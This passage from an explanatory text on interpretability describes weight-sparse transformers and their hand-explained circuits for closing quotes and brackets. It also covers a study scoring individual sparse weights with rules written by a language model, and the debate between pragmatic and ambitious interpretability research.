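A middle course is to train language models on ordinary text or code while constraining them to be easier to interpret. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this by setting most weights to zero, as described in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many places.

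Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss below 0.15 when everything else was mean-ablated. The nodes in these circuits are individual neurons and channels, which are much smaller than heads and MLP layers, and each edge is one nonzero weight. On average, the circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model with the same loss on code. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance.

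The circuit that predicts closing quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is active at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to predict the closing one. These components have 41 edges in total, so 32 are unused in this task.

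The bracket task is to close a Python list with `]` if it is flat or `]]` if it is nested. One head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, much like the head in `frac_prevs`. A second head promotes `]]` only if that average is high enough. The core of this circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges.

If this account is right, the model should mistake long nested lists for flat ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with 2 opening brackets in 10 tokens averages 0.2, so the model correctly predicts `]]`. If the list grows to 20 tokens, the average falls to 0.1 and the model should treat it as flat. Gao and colleagues found that the full sparse model does make this mistake on long lists, and that dense models of similar ability fail on them too. This suggests that the dense models also use an average, though other mechanisms could fail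 on the same lists.

The main drawback of sparse models is reduced capability. For a model of a given total size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger improves both, but the researchers couldn't keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They have also trained sparse models alongside an existing dense one, using linear maps to translate between their activations, but those results are preliminary.

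The three circuits that they explained by hand were chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day of work. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, instead sampled nonzero MLP weights from across a model. They set one weight to zero and recorded where the predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "after a verb of speaking". To test the rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, and measured how much of the damage this repaired:

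$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}_{\text{rule}} - \text{CE}_{\text{original}}}{\text{CE}_{\text{removed}} - \text{CE}_{\text{original}}}$$

For a rule to count as good, restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to recover at least 75% of the cross-entropy loss on new text. Restoring the weight everywhere else could recover at most 25%. The rule also could not apply to more than half of all positions.

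| Model | Nonzero weights that reliably passed |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, trained on code | 15.0% |
| Sparse model, trained on short stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model with the same architecture, trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense language model | 0.4% |

Sparsity clearly helps, but even in the best model, most of the nonzero weights have no short description of this kind. And a rule for when a weight matters doesn't explain what the weight does. These weights and circuits can serve as a reference for testing other methods, but they have the same limitation as the neurons of the Sparse Transformer.

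### The dispute over research effort

Critics argue that work on small models has taken a lot of effort and produced few useful tools. Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2023) reviewed over 300 works in *Toward Transparent AI* and called for benchmarks based on tasks that matter in practice. Casper, a co-author, developed the criticism in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023). His best argument is that researchers can choose toy tasks that their methods can handle, so success shows little about other problems. He accepts tests with known answers and favors some, such as planting a flaw in a network and seeing whether a tool helps people find it.

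Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Its leader, Neel Nanda, had earlier worked out the Fourier algorithm. The team now starts from a safety problem, chooses a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest method first. This approach is meant to show researchers quickly when they are wrong. An elegant explanation of a small model can seem like progress for years, but researchers can directly test whether a method for detecting harmful requests beats a linear probe. *MIB*'s results for SAEs support the team's emphasis on simple baselines.

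Leo Gao, who led the work on weight-sparse models, defends full reverse engineering in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argues that a method that does well on today's measurable tasks may stop working when models change, and that without an explanation nobody can predict when. Knowing the mechanism lets researchers make predictions about untested situations. The bracket circuit is a small example, since understanding it led researchers to a failure that also occurs in dense models. Gao also argues that this work has its own measures of progress, such as the size of the circuits.

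The dispute is partly about scale. If complete explanations remain limited to models with tens of millions of nonzero weights, they can help with larger models only where the models share mechanisms, and the results for addition show how much can change between small and large models. The pragmatic approach avoids this problem by studying large models directly, but it depends on how well the chosen tasks represent the dangers that researchers care about, and those dangers may not yet exist in any model they can test.
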